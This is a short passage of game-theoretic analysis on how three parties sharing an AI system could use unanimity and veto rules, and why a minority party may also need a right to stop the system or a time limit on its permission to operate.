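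A unanimity rule also weakens the alternatives, without damaging anything. Suppose that parties 1 and 2 can't withdraw their resources from the project, and that the AI does nothing unless all three parties agree. Every coalition of one or two parties then gets 0. The stable plans are those with t between 0 and 1, from (1, 1, 1) to (4/3, 4/3, 0). Party 3 can refuse any plan that would leave it worse off than an idle AI would.

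The veto protects party 3, however, only because the AI stays idle until everyone agrees. Suppose instead that the AI already spends all three units on activity 1 and will continue until everyone agrees to a change. The payoffs are (2, 2, −2). Parties 1 and 2 can't do better than this, so they will veto any plan that would help party 3, and the existing plan is the only one in the core. Party 3 still has its veto, but to protect itself it would also need a right to stop the system, or a date on which the system's permission to operate expires.
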